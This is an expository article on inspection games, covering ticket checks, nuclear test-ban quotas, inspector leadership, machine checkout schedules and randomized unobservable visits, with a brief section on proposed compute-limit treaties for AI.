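# Inspection games and the mathematics of scheduling verification

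## What an inspection game is

An inspection game is a mathematical model of two parties, one of which checks whether the other keeps to a set of rules. The rules may come from a treaty, a tax code or the conditions of a train ticket. The checking party (the inspector) has too few people or too little money to check everything. The other party (the operator) may gain from a violation and will time it carefully. Avenhaus and Krieger (2020), in *Inspection Games over Time*, take the inspector's aim, to deter violations "by the risk of early detection", from a 1972 nuclear safeguards document. Von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, lists tax auditing, fare evasion and environmental pollution among the other uses.

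The operator's deliberate choice is what separates these models from quality control, since a machine does not pick its moment to fail. They also differ from search problems. A submarine hiding from a destroyer has an opponent, but it breaks no rule by hiding, and nobody is trying to persuade it to stop. (The border with quality control is a bit leaky. An engineer who fears the worst can plan as if an adversary had timed the breakdown, and some inspection schedules began that way.)

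### Ticket checks in Munich

In July 1997 the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* reported a complaint by Munich's city treasurer that fines from ticket inspections on public transport covered only about half the cost of the inspectors. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, treated this as a game theory problem. Many passengers would ride without paying if the whole network had a single inspector, but if every passenger were checked, everyone would pay the fare and a large staff would collect no fines.

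To illustrate Avenhaus's formulas with invented figures, suppose the fare is 3 euros, the fine is 60 euros, and checking one passenger costs 1.50 euros. A passenger with a ticket pays 3 euros. A passenger without one pays, on average, 60 euros times the probability of a check. These amounts are equal when the probability of a check is 3/60, or 5%. Each check costs the network 1.50 euros and brings in 60 euros if the passenger has no ticket, so checking pays for itself only when more than 1.50/60, or 2.5%, of passengers travel without a ticket.

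No pair of fixed habits is stable here. If the network never checks, passengers stop paying. Checks then become profitable, but once the network starts checking, passengers pay again and the checks waste money. The cycle stops only when the network checks a random 5% of passengers and 2.5% of passengers ride without a ticket. Game theorists call this an equilibrium because neither side can do better by changing only its own behaviour. A player who chooses at random with set probabilities is using a mixed strategy, and one who always makes the same choice is using a pure strategy.

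Each side's probability depends on the other side's payoffs. The check rate is the fare divided by the fine, regardless of what a check costs. The dodging rate is the cost of a check divided by the fine. Doubling the fine halves both rates.

At the equilibrium, fines exactly cover the cost of the checks, so the treasurer's "half" needs an explanation. Avenhaus found that Munich's figures roughly fit the formula for the check rate. He suspected that the checks were not really random, because habitual dodgers often recognised the inspectors first. Passengers also differ in how often, when and how long they travel, and the inspectors took too little account of that.

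### The one-shot game

A treaty inspector wants compliance, not revenue, and Avenhaus's second model leaves the cost of inspection out. If the operator complies, both sides score zero. An undetected violation gains the operator d, and a detected one costs it b. Write β for the miss probability, the chance that an inspection fails to find a violation already under way, so that the detection probability is 1 − β. A violation is then worth, on average,

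dβ − b(1 − β).

The operator has nothing to gain from cheating once this is zero or less, and rearranging gives the deterrence threshold:

1 − β ≥ d/(b + d).

At equality the operator is indifferent, which by convention usually counts as deterrence. Only the ratio of d to b matters.

| Gain if missed (d) | Cost if caught (b) | Detection probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 10% |
| 1 | 4 | 20% |
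| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 1 | 80% |
| 1 | 0 | 100% |

The same formula gives the ticket rule. A dodger who gets away with it saves 3 euros, and one who is caught is 57 euros worse off than an honest passenger, so the threshold is 3/(57 + 3), or 5% again.

The threshold applies to the overall probability of detecting a violation, which includes the probability that the inspector visits at all. If d = 1 and b = 4, the threshold is 20%. An inspector whose visits find 80% of violations must then visit with a probability of at least 0.25, since 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2. If d = 9 and b = 1, the threshold is 90%, which the same inspector cannot reach even by visiting every time. Repeated visits to the same violation might help if their errors were independent. Otherwise, the remedy is a better instrument or a heavier penalty.

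The weak point is d and b, which nobody can measure. Avenhaus and Krieger call them political parameters. They note that for a single state, assuming values for gains and losses is equivalent to picking a required detection probability. For several states with different incentives it is not, because each state has its own threshold. Administrators at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear material, tried to work with the technical figure anyway, and the statistician Carl A. Bennett commented, "They are looking for a technical solution of a political problem."

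Officials and political scientists have also complained that the model treats a state that has just ratified a treaty as a possible cheat. Avenhaus's answer, which seems right, is that compliance is an equilibrium only if no departure from it leaves the operator better off, and showing this requires working out the departures. Airport security likewise searches every handbag without suspecting any particular passenger.

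### Planning for the worst case

Suppose an inspector can visit only one of two depots tonight. The operator gains 3 from an undetected theft at depot A and 1 from one at depot B, but gains nothing if the inspector visits the depot where the theft takes place. The game is zero-sum, meaning that the inspector loses whatever the operator gains.

If the inspector always visits depot A, the operator steals from B and the inspector loses 1; if the inspector always visits B, the operator steals from A and the loss is 3. But if the inspector visits A with probability 3/4, the expected loss is 3 × 1/4 = 0.75 from a theft at A and 1 × 3/4 = 0.75 from a theft at B. The expected loss is therefore 0.75 wherever the operator steals, and no other plan guarantees a smaller one. Choosing the plan with the smallest worst-case expected loss is called the minimax approach. When the inspector chooses dates instead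 of depots, this approach gives a minimax schedule, which has the smallest worst-case expected loss over all possible violation times.

The inspector could publish the figure of 3/4 without losing anything, as long as tonight's draw stays secret. The same is true in every zero-sum game with this kind of solution.

In inspection models the loss is often the detection delay, the time between the start of a violation and its detection. If the operator is certain to cheat, the game is zero-sum, because the operator wants to lengthen the delay and the inspector wants to shorten it. The solution then depends only on technical quantities such as the number of visits and the probability of missing a violation. If the operator may also comply, the game is non-zero-sum, because compliance can be the better outcome for both. In Avenhaus and Krieger's model, the operator's gain from a violation grows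 with the delay at a rate d per unit of time, and detection brings a penalty b. The operator then complies if the expected delay is shorter than b/d. For example, if the gain is 1 a month and the penalty is 4, the operator complies when the expected delay is shorter than four months.

They also show that, in many of these games, the best schedule against an operator who is certain to cheat is still an equilibrium choice when the operator prefers to comply. So an inspector can often choose the dates without knowing b and d, but needs to know them to tell whether those dates will deter cheating.

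### Misses and false alarms

*Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) bases its general framework on the similarity between an inspector with imperfect evidence and a statistician testing a hypothesis. The inspector can miss a violation, with probability β, or raise a false alarm when there is none, with probability α. An inspector who counts items in a random sample can miss the falsified ones but will not accuse an honest operator. One who weighs or measures items can make both errors, because instruments are noisy. Raising the alarm threshold for a given instrument lowers α but raises β.

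False alarms harm both sides, and they weaken deterrence because an honest operator suffers too. If a false alarm reduces the operator's payoff by f, the threshold in the one-shot game rises to (d + fα)/(b + d). With d = 1, b = 4, f = 1 and α = 5%, it rises only from 20% to 21%.

The larger problem is the inspector's incentive. If the operator always complies, an inspection can only produce false alarms, so an inspector who is free to skip it will do so, and the operator then does better by violating. As in the ticket example, the only equilibrium is mixed. Suppose a missed violation is 10 units worse for the inspector than a detected one, a false alarm lowers the inspector's payoff by 1 unit, α is 5% and β is 20%. Avenhaus's formula then gives a violation probability of 1/161, or about 0.6%.

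Avenhaus removes that remainder by changing the rules. Under inspector leadership, the inspector announces that it will always inspect, states the false alarm probability α it will use, and commits to both before the operator moves. It picks the value of α at which the operator no longer gains by cheating, and in equilibrium the operator complies. Only the inspector has this advantage, since an operator can hardly announce a violation in advance.

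### Four choices that define a model

Most of the models cover a reference period T, often a year. At the end of the period, the inspector makes a thorough check that finds any violation with certainty, which Avenhaus and Krieger admit is an idealisation. During the period, the inspector makes k lighter visits, called interim inspections. Avenhaus and Krieger sort the models by four choices.

Inspection games differ first in what counts as success. The inspector may want to detect a violation as early as possible, or it may have to detect it within a critical time, in which case it either wins or loses because later detection is of no use. For nuclear material, this deadline is based on the time it takes to turn the material into weapon parts.

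An inspection game can treat time as discrete, with visits and violations possible only at evenly spaced dates, or as continuous. Discrete time suits working days and office hours. Continuous time makes the mathematics easier, but the solution may call for a visit at night or on a weekend.

Inspection games also differ in whether each side fixes its plan at the start or decides as it goes along, which gives four combinations. The operator can adapt only to what it notices, so it matters a great deal whether the visits are observable inspections, meaning the operator can see a visit and commit a violation after it. Avenhaus compared the two cases for a single interim visit and an operator who will cheat. The inspector's best plan is one fixed date if the operator sees the visit, but the inspector has to draw the date at random if the operator does not.

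The last choice is which errors can happen: none, misses only, or both misses and false alarms. The deadline models use only discrete time, so the choices combine into 36 types of model. Mathematicians have solved only some of them.

All 36 describe periodic inspection, in which nobody observes the site between visits. The alternative is continuous monitoring by sensors, cameras, logs or resident staff, which eliminates these gaps but adds cost and does not remove the errors.

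### From test bans to computing power

*Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) divides the history of its subject into three phases. From about 1961 to 1968, the work concerned a ban on nuclear tests and was mostly pure game theory. Dresher's 1962 model was probably the first inspection game in the open literature. From 1968 to about 1985, the work centered on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Inspectors under that treaty compare recorded amounts of nuclear material with their own measurements, so the models had to include measurement error and statistics. The third phase, after 1985, brought treaties on intermediate-range missiles, conventional forces in Europe and chemical weapons, as well as apparent failures of nuclear safeguards in Iraq and North Korea. Avenhaus and Krieger think that inspectors under treaties other than the Non-Proliferation Treaty have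 used these models less than they could.

A treaty on computing power would be a new case. The usual proposal caps the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that anyone may use to train an AI system. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight sets of proposals. Four of them name a threshold, with outright bans starting anywhere from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, and two of those four also cap the speed of computation. The strictest is the draft by Scher and colleagues (2025), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and require monitoring from 10^22. They would rather limit what a system can do, but operations are easier to define and count. By their estimate, 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP, so 1,600 would reach the 10^24 limit in about the same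 time.

No such treaty is in force. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) treats these agreements as proposals, and *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) examines what one would need before rivals could sign it. Diplomacy between the United States and China has been about other things. In September 2026 Washington proposed a system of alerts for AI incidents and kept chip export controls out of the talks (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). In November the two presidents agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, which is a rule about how AI is used rather than about computing power (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

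Applying inspection games here has two limits. The models assume that the inspector knows about the site, but Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a determined state might hide a data center with the power of 10,000 to 100,000 H100 chips. The second limit is the size of b, the penalty for getting caught. In Finke's pessimistic case, no signatory could halt another's AI development on its own, so the main consequence is damage to reputation. If that damage is small compared with the gain from a secret lead, the detection probability needed moves towards the bottom row of the table, where only certain detection deters.

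## A test ban with a fixed quota of inspections

Seismographs can pick up an underground nuclear test, but the record may look much like that of a small earthquake. Sending a team to the site would settle many doubtful cases. The inspected country will want few visits, so a treaty might allow only a fixed number, far fewer than the number of suspicious events. Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, worked out how an inspector should use this quota. His model also fits an inspector who checks items from an assembly line under a limit on military production.

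### One visit in three periods

The game runs over n periods, which represent seismic events in the case of a test ban, and the inspector has m visits. The operator commits at most one violation. In each period the inspector decides whether to visit while the operator decides whether to violate, and the operator then sees whether a visit took place. A visit finds a violation only if both fall in the same period, so this is a deadline model with a critical time of one period. The inspector scores +1 for catching a violation, −1 for missing one and 0 if the operator complies to the end. The operator's score is the negative of the inspector's.

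Write v(n, m) for the value of the game, which is the average score the inspector can guarantee with n periods and m visits left. A violation settles the score at once. Compliance leads on to a smaller game, with one period fewer and, if the inspector has just made a visit, one visit fewer. The inspector's scores in any period are therefore:

| | Operator complies | Operator violates |
|---|---|---|
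| Inspector visits | v(n−1, m−1) | +1 |
| Inspector does not visit | v(n−1, m) | −1 |

If no visits are left, the operator violates without being caught, so v(n, 0) = −1. If there is a visit for every remaining period, the operator complies, so v(n, n) = 0.

In between, both sides have to randomise. Let p be the probability of a visit in the current period. If the operator violates, the inspector scores p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average. If the operator complies, the average is p × v(n−1, m−1) + (1 − p) × v(n−1, m). The inspector's best p makes the two equal, which gives

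p = [1 + v(n−1, m)] / [2 + v(n−1, m) − v(n−1, m−1)],

and putting this into 2p − 1 gives Dresher's recursion:

v(n, m) = [v(n−1, m) + v(n−1, m−1)] / [2 + v(n−1, m) − v(n−1, m−1)].

Take one visit and two periods. Here v(1, 1) = 0 and v(1, 0) = −1, so v(2, 1) = −1/3 and p = 1/3. For one visit and three periods, the recursion uses that −1/3 together with v(2, 0) = −1:

v(3, 1) = (−1/3 − 1) / (2 − 1/3 + 1) = (−4/3) / (8/3) = −1/2.

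Since 2p − 1 = −1/2, the inspector visits in the first period with probability 1/4. If it does not, it visits in the second with probability 1/3, and otherwise in the third. The overall probabilities of a visit in the three periods are therefore 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2.

The inspector favours the last period because, while the visit is unused, a violation in any period risks being caught, and once it is used the operator can violate safely. If the inspector instead gave each period a probability of 1/3, the operator could wait for the visit and violate afterwards. This would work whenever the visit came in the first or second period, so the inspector's average payoff would fall to −2/3.

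Even odds would be right if the operator could not see the visits. Under Avenhaus and Krieger's formulas, the inspector's loss is 1/3 when the visit is hidden and 1/2 when the operator can see it. Operators can also learn about visits to other sites. Guzman, Riffo and colleagues (2022), in *A Sequential Stackelberg Game for Dynamic Inspection Problems*, model a group of inspected parties who tell each other about every visit as it happens.

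### Larger quotas and weaker visits

Dresher also solved the recursion in general. Write C(n, m) for the number of ways to choose m periods out of n. Then

v(n, m) = −C(n−1, m) / [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, m)].

For n = 3 and m = 1 this is −2/(1 + 3), or −1/2 again. Ten suspicious events give the following:

| Visits allowed | Value to the inspector | Probability of visiting the first event |
|---|---|---|
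| 1 | −0.82 | 9% |
| 3 | −0.48 | 26% |
| 5 | −0.20 | 40% |
| 7 | −0.04 | 48% |
| 9 | −0.001 | 50% |

With ten events, five visits remove most of the loss, and the last few visits reduce it very little. Even with nine visits, the inspector should leave the first event uninspected about half the time.

These figures assume that the operator loses exactly as much by being caught as it gains by getting away with a violation. Von Stengel sets the gain at 1 and allows any penalty b. With a single visit, the inspector gives each period before the last the same probability of a visit, and the last period 1 + b times that probability. If b = 9 and there are three periods, the probabilities are 1/12, 1/12 and 10/12, and the operator's average gain drops to 1/6. A heavy penalty lets the inspector save its visit for longer, because even a small chance of a visit is then enough to deter the operator.

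Dresher assumed that a visit always detects a test carried out in the same period. In practice, a team that digs at the site of a real test might well find nothing, and Avenhaus and Krieger extended the game to cover this. If the miss probability β is small, the earlier solution still holds with b replaced by b(1 − β) − dβ, the average penalty in a period with a visit. With b = d = 1 and a miss probability of 20%, the average penalty is 0.6, and the operator's gain in the three-period game rises from 0.50 to 0.56.

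The solution changes abruptly when β exceeds b/(b + d), which is 50% here. Above that value, the operator would violate even if it knew the inspector was coming, so doubling the quota would not deter it. It is certain to violate at some point and is equally likely to do so in any period. The inspector's best strategy is to visit with probability m/n.

### Announcing the odds

Dresher's scoring gives the inspector a better result when it catches a violation than when there is none. But for someone who wants the treaty to work, a caught violation is a failure, though a smaller one than a missed violation. *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game* (Maschler, 1966) therefore drops the zero-sum assumption.

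Suppose the inspector loses 0.5 when it catches a violation and 1 when it misses one, while the operator's payoffs stay as they were. With one visit and three periods, the inspector's probabilities do not change, since they depend only on what makes the operator indifferent. The operator's probabilities do change, and von Stengel's formulas imply that it violates with probability 40% in the first period and, if there has been no violation or visit yet, 67% in the second. Overall, the operator gets away with a violation 70% of the time, is caught 20% of the time, and complies throughout 10% of the time. The average payoff is −0.8 for the inspector and +0.5 for the operator.

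The inspector's own incentives explain why there is so much cheating. If the operator were sure to comply in the first period, the inspector would save its visit, but an operator who was sure of that would violate. The inspector has reason to use a visit only if some cheating remains. Avenhaus and Krieger conclude that no inspector strategy deters cheating completely when both sides choose simultaneously.

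Maschler's remedy was inspector leadership. The inspector announces its odds in advance and lets a roulette wheel decide, with a quarter of the wheel marked "visit" in the first period. At those odds the operator gains 0.5 on average whether it violates now or waits. The inspector, however, is much better off if it waits. By marking slightly more than a quarter of the wheel, the inspector can turn the operator's tie into a preference for waiting, at almost no cost to itself. (Maschler simply assumed that an indifferent operator would do what suits the inspector, and pointed to this small adjustment for anyone who doubted it.)

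The operator now complies for as long as the inspector has a visit left. In the example, the wheel uses up the visit in one of the first two periods half the time, and the operator then violates without risk. The other half of the time, the operator complies to the end, so the inspector never catches a violation. The inspector's score improves from −0.8 to −0.5, and the operator still averages +0.5.

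Under a quota, leadership moves all the cheating to the time after the last visit rather than eliminating it. The values in the table for ten events, without their minus signs, are the probabilities that the operator ends up with a free violation under leadership. The probability is 48% with three visits and 20% with five.

In Dresher's original zero-sum game, the announcement does not help the inspector. The inspector's score is the operator's with the sign reversed, so when the operator is indifferent between violating and waiting, the inspector is indifferent to which one the operator chooses. The inspector's average score in the three-period game is −1/2 with or without the announcement.

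The operator cannot openly announce a violation, but it might still make a silent threat, such as violating later even when the inspector can visit every remaining period. Von Stengel found that, in simultaneous play, such threats support no other equilibrium payoffs. An inspector that expects the operator to carry out the threat still does better to save its visit while the operator complies, because catching a violation later harms it less than running short of visits.

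### Whether the inspector can keep to its plan

All of this depends on the inspector following the wheel, even when doing so is against its interest. Suppose the wheel selects the first of the three periods for a visit. The operator is complying, so the team will find nothing, and afterwards the operator will violate freely, giving the inspector a loss of 1. If the inspector ignores the wheel and stays home, it enters the second period with its visit unused and, if the operator still trusts the announcement, an expected loss of only 1/3.

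The operator would have trouble noticing, because a fair wheel produces no visit in the first period three times out of four. But an operator who expects the inspector to behave like this will go back to violating early, and the inspector will lose the advantage of leadership.

An inspector gains only a little if it can bind itself for the current period but not for later ones. Von Stengel shows that such an inspector still prefers the operator to comply in that period. With the payoffs used above, binding itself for the first period raises its score from −0.8 to −0.75, while binding itself for the whole game raises it to −0.5.

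A public draw would be more convincing, and von Stengel suggests that a treaty could include one. The operator must not learn the result before it acts, because it would then violate whenever the result was "no visit". The method suits seismic events well because the draw can follow the event, when it is too late to take back a test. In other settings, the violation would have to leave traces that last until after the draw.

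The inspector can also commit to an alarm rule rather than to dates. In *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992), the inspector announces which measurements will make it raise an alarm. The operator then decides whether to violate and how to spread the violation over time, and neither side can revise its plan afterwards. If the payoffs do not depend on the date, the overall probabilities of a false alarm and of a miss are enough to judge the whole procedure. As in the one-shot game, the operator complies under the best announced rule. Avenhaus and Okada report that various international safeguards systems already work on this principle. This is believable, since an operator that sees the same measurements can check whether the inspector followed its rule, which it cannot do when the inspector randomizes in private.

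Von Stengel also suggests replacing the quota with a frequency of visits written into the treaty. With b = d = 1 the deterrence threshold is 50%, so a public coin toss after each event, weighted very slightly towards a visit, would make violation unattractive every time. Over ten events that means about five visits on average. Under a fixed quota of five, the operator can violate with no risk of inspection 20% of the time, even under leadership. The coin toss removes that opportunity because the visits never run out. It also removes the inspector's reason to save a visit for later, although the inspector may still want to save money. The drawback is that the host country no longer knows how many teams it will have to admit. A fair coin gives more than five visits in ten events about 38% of the time, and a government that asked for a quota to limit intrusion may well refuse.

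### More than one violation

An operator may need only one nuclear test, but a thief of nuclear material may need to steal several times to collect enough for a bomb. Von Stengel lets the operator violate repeatedly, at most once per period, with a different reward for each success. The game ends when the inspector catches a violation. The operator then keeps its earlier rewards but incurs a penalty of b times the reward it was trying to get.

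With three periods, one visit and b = 1 still, the inspector's value is −1/2 if the operator wants a single violation worth 1. It is −3/4 if the operator wants two violations worth 1 each, and −3 if the second theft completes a bomb and is worth 10. In all three cases the inspector should visit in the first period with probability 1/4. The inspector's strategy depends on the penalty factor and on how many periods and visits remain, but not on how many violations the operator intends, how many have succeeded or what they are worth. The operator's strategy does depend on these things. It violates in the first period with probability 1/4 if it wants a single violation, and 5/12 if it wants two worth 1 each.

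This matters because an inspector that stayed away in a period usually doesn't know what happened in it, while a recursion like Dresher's implicitly assumes that both sides know which smaller game comes next. The assumption is harmless when only one violation is possible, because if it has already succeeded, nothing the inspector does makes any difference, and it may as well act as if the violation were still to come. With several violations the inspector's ignorance could be serious, but von Stengel's result removes the difficulty by showing that the inspector's best move is the same whether or not a violation occurred in the uninspected period.

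Dresher came close to finding this. He solved the game for one violation and for the maximum possible number, but he gave only the values. Von Stengel thinks Dresher would probably have noticed the pattern if he had computed the visit probabilities. The pattern still has no intuitive explanation. Von Stengel tried unsuccessfully to take one from a related game, and he regards the algebraic proof as the best account available.

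The rule that a catch ends the game also matters. In *On the Inspection Game*, Ferguson and Melolidakis study a version in which play continues after a catch. A firm has 20 truckloads of toxic waste and 20 days. Disposing of a load legally costs 0.5, dumping it in the river costs nothing, and the firm loses 1 each time the inspector catches it dumping. The inspector can watch on only one day. The inspector's best plan is to watch on the first day with probability one half, rather than hold the inspection back on the maxim that "the threat is more powerful than the execution". The firm has a load to get rid of every day and gains nothing by waiting, and with these odds dumping on the first day has an expected loss of 0.5, the same as the cost of legal disposal. For arms control, Ferguson and Melolidakis prefer von Stengel's rule, under which a single catch ends the game.

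The most doubtful assumption in von Stengel's model is that the penalty is proportional to the reward at stake. He proves that the inspector's strategy is independent of past violations only if this holds. Suppose instead that the penalty is always 1, that the thefts are worth 1 and then 10, and that two periods and one visit remain. The inspector should visit now with probability 1/3 if the first theft has not yet succeeded and 10/21, or about 48%, if it has, but the inspector does not know whether it has. Von Stengel defends proportionality by arguing that the operator, at least, knows what is at stake. But other governments decide the penalty, and it is not obvious that they would punish the theft that completes a bomb ten times as hard as the one before it.

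## Inspections the operator cannot see, when the start of a violation is unknown

In Dresher's game, a visit is useful only in the period when the violation happens. Many violations last longer. Stolen material stays missing, and a factory that saves money by piping its waste into a river will probably keep doing so. A later visit can still find such a violation, so the inspector wants a short detection delay. Mathematicians first studied this problem in the inspection of machines.

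### Failures that nobody notices

A stored missile may stop working months before anyone notices, and the owner of a standby generator may learn that it is broken only when the power fails. Nakagawa's textbook chapter *Inspection Policies* uses both examples. Checks and undetected failures each cost money. In *Determining Checkout Intervals for Systems Subject to Random Failures* (1960), written for the American defence research institute RAND, Kamins looked for the interval between checks that gives a military system the most readiness for its cost. He also compared periodic checks with continuous ones. His method assumes that equipment does not age, so an old unit is no more likely to fail in the next hour than a new one.

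In 1961, the mathematician Cyrus Derman studied how to schedule checks on a unit that fails after a random time, without assuming that the probabilities are known. *Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time* (Rothenstein and Zamir, 2002) describes his problem, in which each check has a cost, as does each hour of undetected failure. Derman derived a minimax schedule for the total cost.

Suppose a machine runs for 100 hours, a check costs 100 euros and an hour of undetected failure costs 10 euros. Checks never miss a failure, and the last one takes place at the end of the run. The worst moment for a failure is just after a check, because the failure then lasts until the next one. With a check every 25 hours, a failure at the start costs 250 euros plus 100 euros for one check, or 350 euros in total. A failure just after the third check also lasts 25 hours, but the owner has already paid for three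 checks and needs a fourth to find it, so the total is 650 euros. Evenly spaced checks are therefore more frequent than necessary early in the run.

The owner can do better by making all these worst cases cost the same. One check costs as much as ten hours of undetected failure, so each gap must be ten hours shorter than the one before. Gaps of 40, 30, 20 and 10 hours put the checks at hours 40, 70, 90 and 100, and a failure at the start or just after any check then costs 500 euros. With three checks spaced the same way, such a failure would cost 533 euros, and a fifth check would not lower the cost below 500.

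Owners usually know something about when their machines fail. *Minimax surveillance schedules with partial information* (Roeloffs, 1963) derives the minimax schedule for an owner who knows one percentile of the failure time, for example that a tenth of all units fail within the first 1,000 hours. *Minimax inspection strategies for single unit systems* (Beichelt, 1981) covers other kinds of partial information and allows for replacing the failed unit.

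Keller (1974), in *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure*, simplified the calculation by treating checks as a flow instead of a list of dates. If the owner makes n(t) checks per hour at time t, the gap between checks is about 1/n(t), and a failure goes unnoticed for about half of that. Write c₁ for the price of a check, c₂ for the hourly loss and h for the failure rate. Each hour the owner then pays c₁n for checks and loses about c₂h/(2n) to undetected failures, and the sum is smallest when

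n = √(c₂h / 2c₁).

With the prices above and one failure in 500 hours on average, this means a check every 100 hours. The owner spends 1 euro an hour on checks and loses 1 euro an hour to undetected failures. Nakagawa's chapter compares Keller's method with an exact one, using the same ratio of prices and a machine that wears out. Keller's method puts the first check at hour 178, 28 hours too early, but the fourteenth at hour 1,033, only 7 hours too late.

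Keller also gave a minimax version for an unknown failure rate. If the expected cost of a failure has to be the same at every moment of a run of length T, the density of checks works out as

n(t) = 1 / (2√(r(T − t))),

where r is c₁/c₂, the hours of undetected failure that cost as much as one check. In the 100-hour example r is 10. The owner begins at a rate of one check per 63 hours and has reached one per 20 hours by hour 90. (A flow is a crude picture of a run with three or four checks, but the checks become more frequent for the same reason as before.) The largest expected cost is now 316 euros instead of 500, mostly because Keller counts half a gap where the earlier calculation counted a whole one. For a machine that seems fair, since a machine cannot wait for the mechanic to leave. A person can.

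### One visit on a secret date

Viscolani (1992) concludes that if the "failure" is the act of a person whose interests conflict with the inspector's, that person should be unable to foresee the checks. Diamond (1982), in *Minimax Policies for Unobservable Inspections*, replaced the machine with such an opponent. The operator starts one violation during the reference period T, and the inspector makes k interim inspections. The operator knows k but never notices an inspection, and both sides fix their plans at the start. The period ends with the usual thorough check. The game is zero-sum, and the operator's gain is the detection delay.

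An agency can test a river for pollution without the factory upstream knowing. Rothenstein and Zamir have pollution in mind when they discuss such inspections, which they call silent. Avenhaus and Krieger also mention inspection by instruments and remote surveillance.

Suppose an inspector makes one visit in a 12-month period. If the visit is always at the end of month 6, an operator who knows this can start a violation on the first day or just after the visit, and it goes undetected for six months either way. Any other fixed date leaves a longer stretch on one side. A fixed starting date doesn't help the operator either, because an inspector who knew it would come a moment later. So both sides have to randomise.

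Choosing the inspection date uniformly at random from the whole year does not help. An operator who starts a violation on the first day still goes undetected for six months on average. The inspector has to come earlier than that on average, but not so early that the operator does better by waiting until the visit has probably passed.

The right balance follows from a small calculation. Let q(t) be the density of the visit date, so that a visit falls in a short interval dt with probability q(t)dt. Suppose the operator is about to start at time t and considers waiting for dt. Waiting makes the violation shorter by dt. But if the visit happens to fall in that interval, an operator who has already started gets caught at once, while one who has waited can carry on until the end of the period, for a time T − t. The loss and the gain cancel when q(t)(T − t) = 1, that is, when

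q(t) = 1/(T − t).

The probabilities have to add up to 1. By time t they add up to ln[T/(T − t)], which reaches 1 at the cut-off

t* = T(1 − 1/e) ≈ 0.632T,

where e is the constant 2.718. An operator who starts at the cut-off can be sure that the visit is over, and the violation lasts for the remaining T/e, or 0.368T. Since waiting brings no gain or loss before the cut-off, every earlier start has the same average delay. In a 12-month period, the inspector makes the visit within the first 7.6 months, and the expected delay is 4.4 months instead of six.

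No violation starts and no visit takes place between the cut-off and the final check. A violation that started after the cut-off would last less than T/e even if it went undetected until the final check, so the operator has no reason to wait that long. A visit after the cut-off would therefore find only violations that a visit at the cut-off would have found sooner.

The inspector draws a random number u between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and visits at time T(1 − e^(−u)). If T is 12 months, a draw of 0.25 means a visit after 2.7 months, 0.5 means 4.7 months, and 0.75 means 6.3 months.

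The 4.4 months is an average, and a single violation can last much longer. If the operator starts at the end of month 3, there is a 29% chance that the visit has already taken place, in which case the violation lasts nine months. A fixed visit at six months would limit every violation to six months. An inspector who cares more about the longest delay than about the average should not randomise in this way.

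### Why the violation often starts on the first day

The operator's odds come from the inspector's side of the same calculation. Let P(t) be the probability that the violation has started by time t. If the inspector postpones the visit by dt, a violation already under way lasts dt longer, which adds P(t)dt to the expected delay. On the other hand, the postponed visit will catch a violation that starts during dt and would otherwise have lasted until T. These effects cancel when P(t) equals the density of the starting date multiplied by T − t. Since P must reach 1 at the cut-off, the solution is

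P(t) = T / [e(T − t)].

At t = 0 this probability is already 1/e, so the operator starts the violation on the first day with a probability of 37% and spreads the rest over the time up to the cut-off. In a 12-month period, there is a 50% chance that it has started by 3.2 months.

The lump at time zero is necessary because very early visits are worthwhile only if there is a substantial chance of the violation starting immediately. If there were almost no chance of a violation in the first days, the inspector would stop visiting then, and the operator could start on the first day and be safe for a while.

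### Visits tied to a calendar

An inspector may be able to come only on certain dates. Krieger (2008), in *On the Asymptotic Behavior of a Discrete Time Inspection Game*, solved the game for one visit and N possible dates, evenly spaced within the period. With visits possible only after 3, 6 or 9 months, the inspector should choose these dates with probabilities 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6. An operator who starts on the first day then has an expected delay of

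3 × 1/3 + 6 × 1/2 + 9 × 1/6 = 5.5 months,

and the result is the same for a start just after the first or the second date.

| Possible dates (N) | Expected delay, as a share of T | In a 12-month period |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 6.0 months |
| 3 | 0.458 | 5.5 months |
| 7 | 0.410 | 4.9 months |
| 12 | 0.392 | 4.7 months |
| 100 | 0.371 | 4.5 months |

The inspector makes one visit in every row, so the improvement comes entirely from the operator's greater uncertainty. The first dozen dates give most of it. Krieger proved that the odds and the delay approach Diamond's values as N grows. This was not obvious, because the delay jumps when a visit moves from just after the start of the violation to just before it.

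Avenhaus and Krieger suggest that an inspector could draw a date from the continuous solution and use the nearest possible inspection date. Krieger had warned in an earlier paper against substituting the continuous probabilities for the discrete ones, and the warning is justified when there are few dates. If the inspector rounds Diamond's date to the nearest of the three quarterly dates, an operator who starts just after the six-month date has an expected delay of 5.9 months, which is hardly better for the inspector than a fixed visit.

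### Several visits from one random number

With two or more visits, an operator who waits until a visit has passed is safe only until the next one. The balance between starting and waiting therefore requires the density of each visit date to be 1 divided by the gap to the next visit. (For the last visit, the gap runs to the final check.)

One might expect the inspector to draw each date separately. Diamond showed that a single random number u is enough. Think of u as a dial. At 0, the first visit takes place at the very start of the period. As the dial turns, all the dates move later, each at a speed equal to the gap between it and the next visit. When the dial reaches 1, each visit has arrived at the point where the next one began, and the last visit has arrived at the cut-off. For any moment before the cut-off, exactly one setting of the dial places a visit there. For two visits, the dates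 are

first visit: T[1 − e^(−u)(e − 1 + u)/(e − 1)]
second visit: T[1 − e^(−u)/(e − 1)].

In a 12-month period, three draws give these dates:

| Random number u | First visit | Second visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 months | 5.7 months |
| 0.5 | 2.6 months | 7.8 months |
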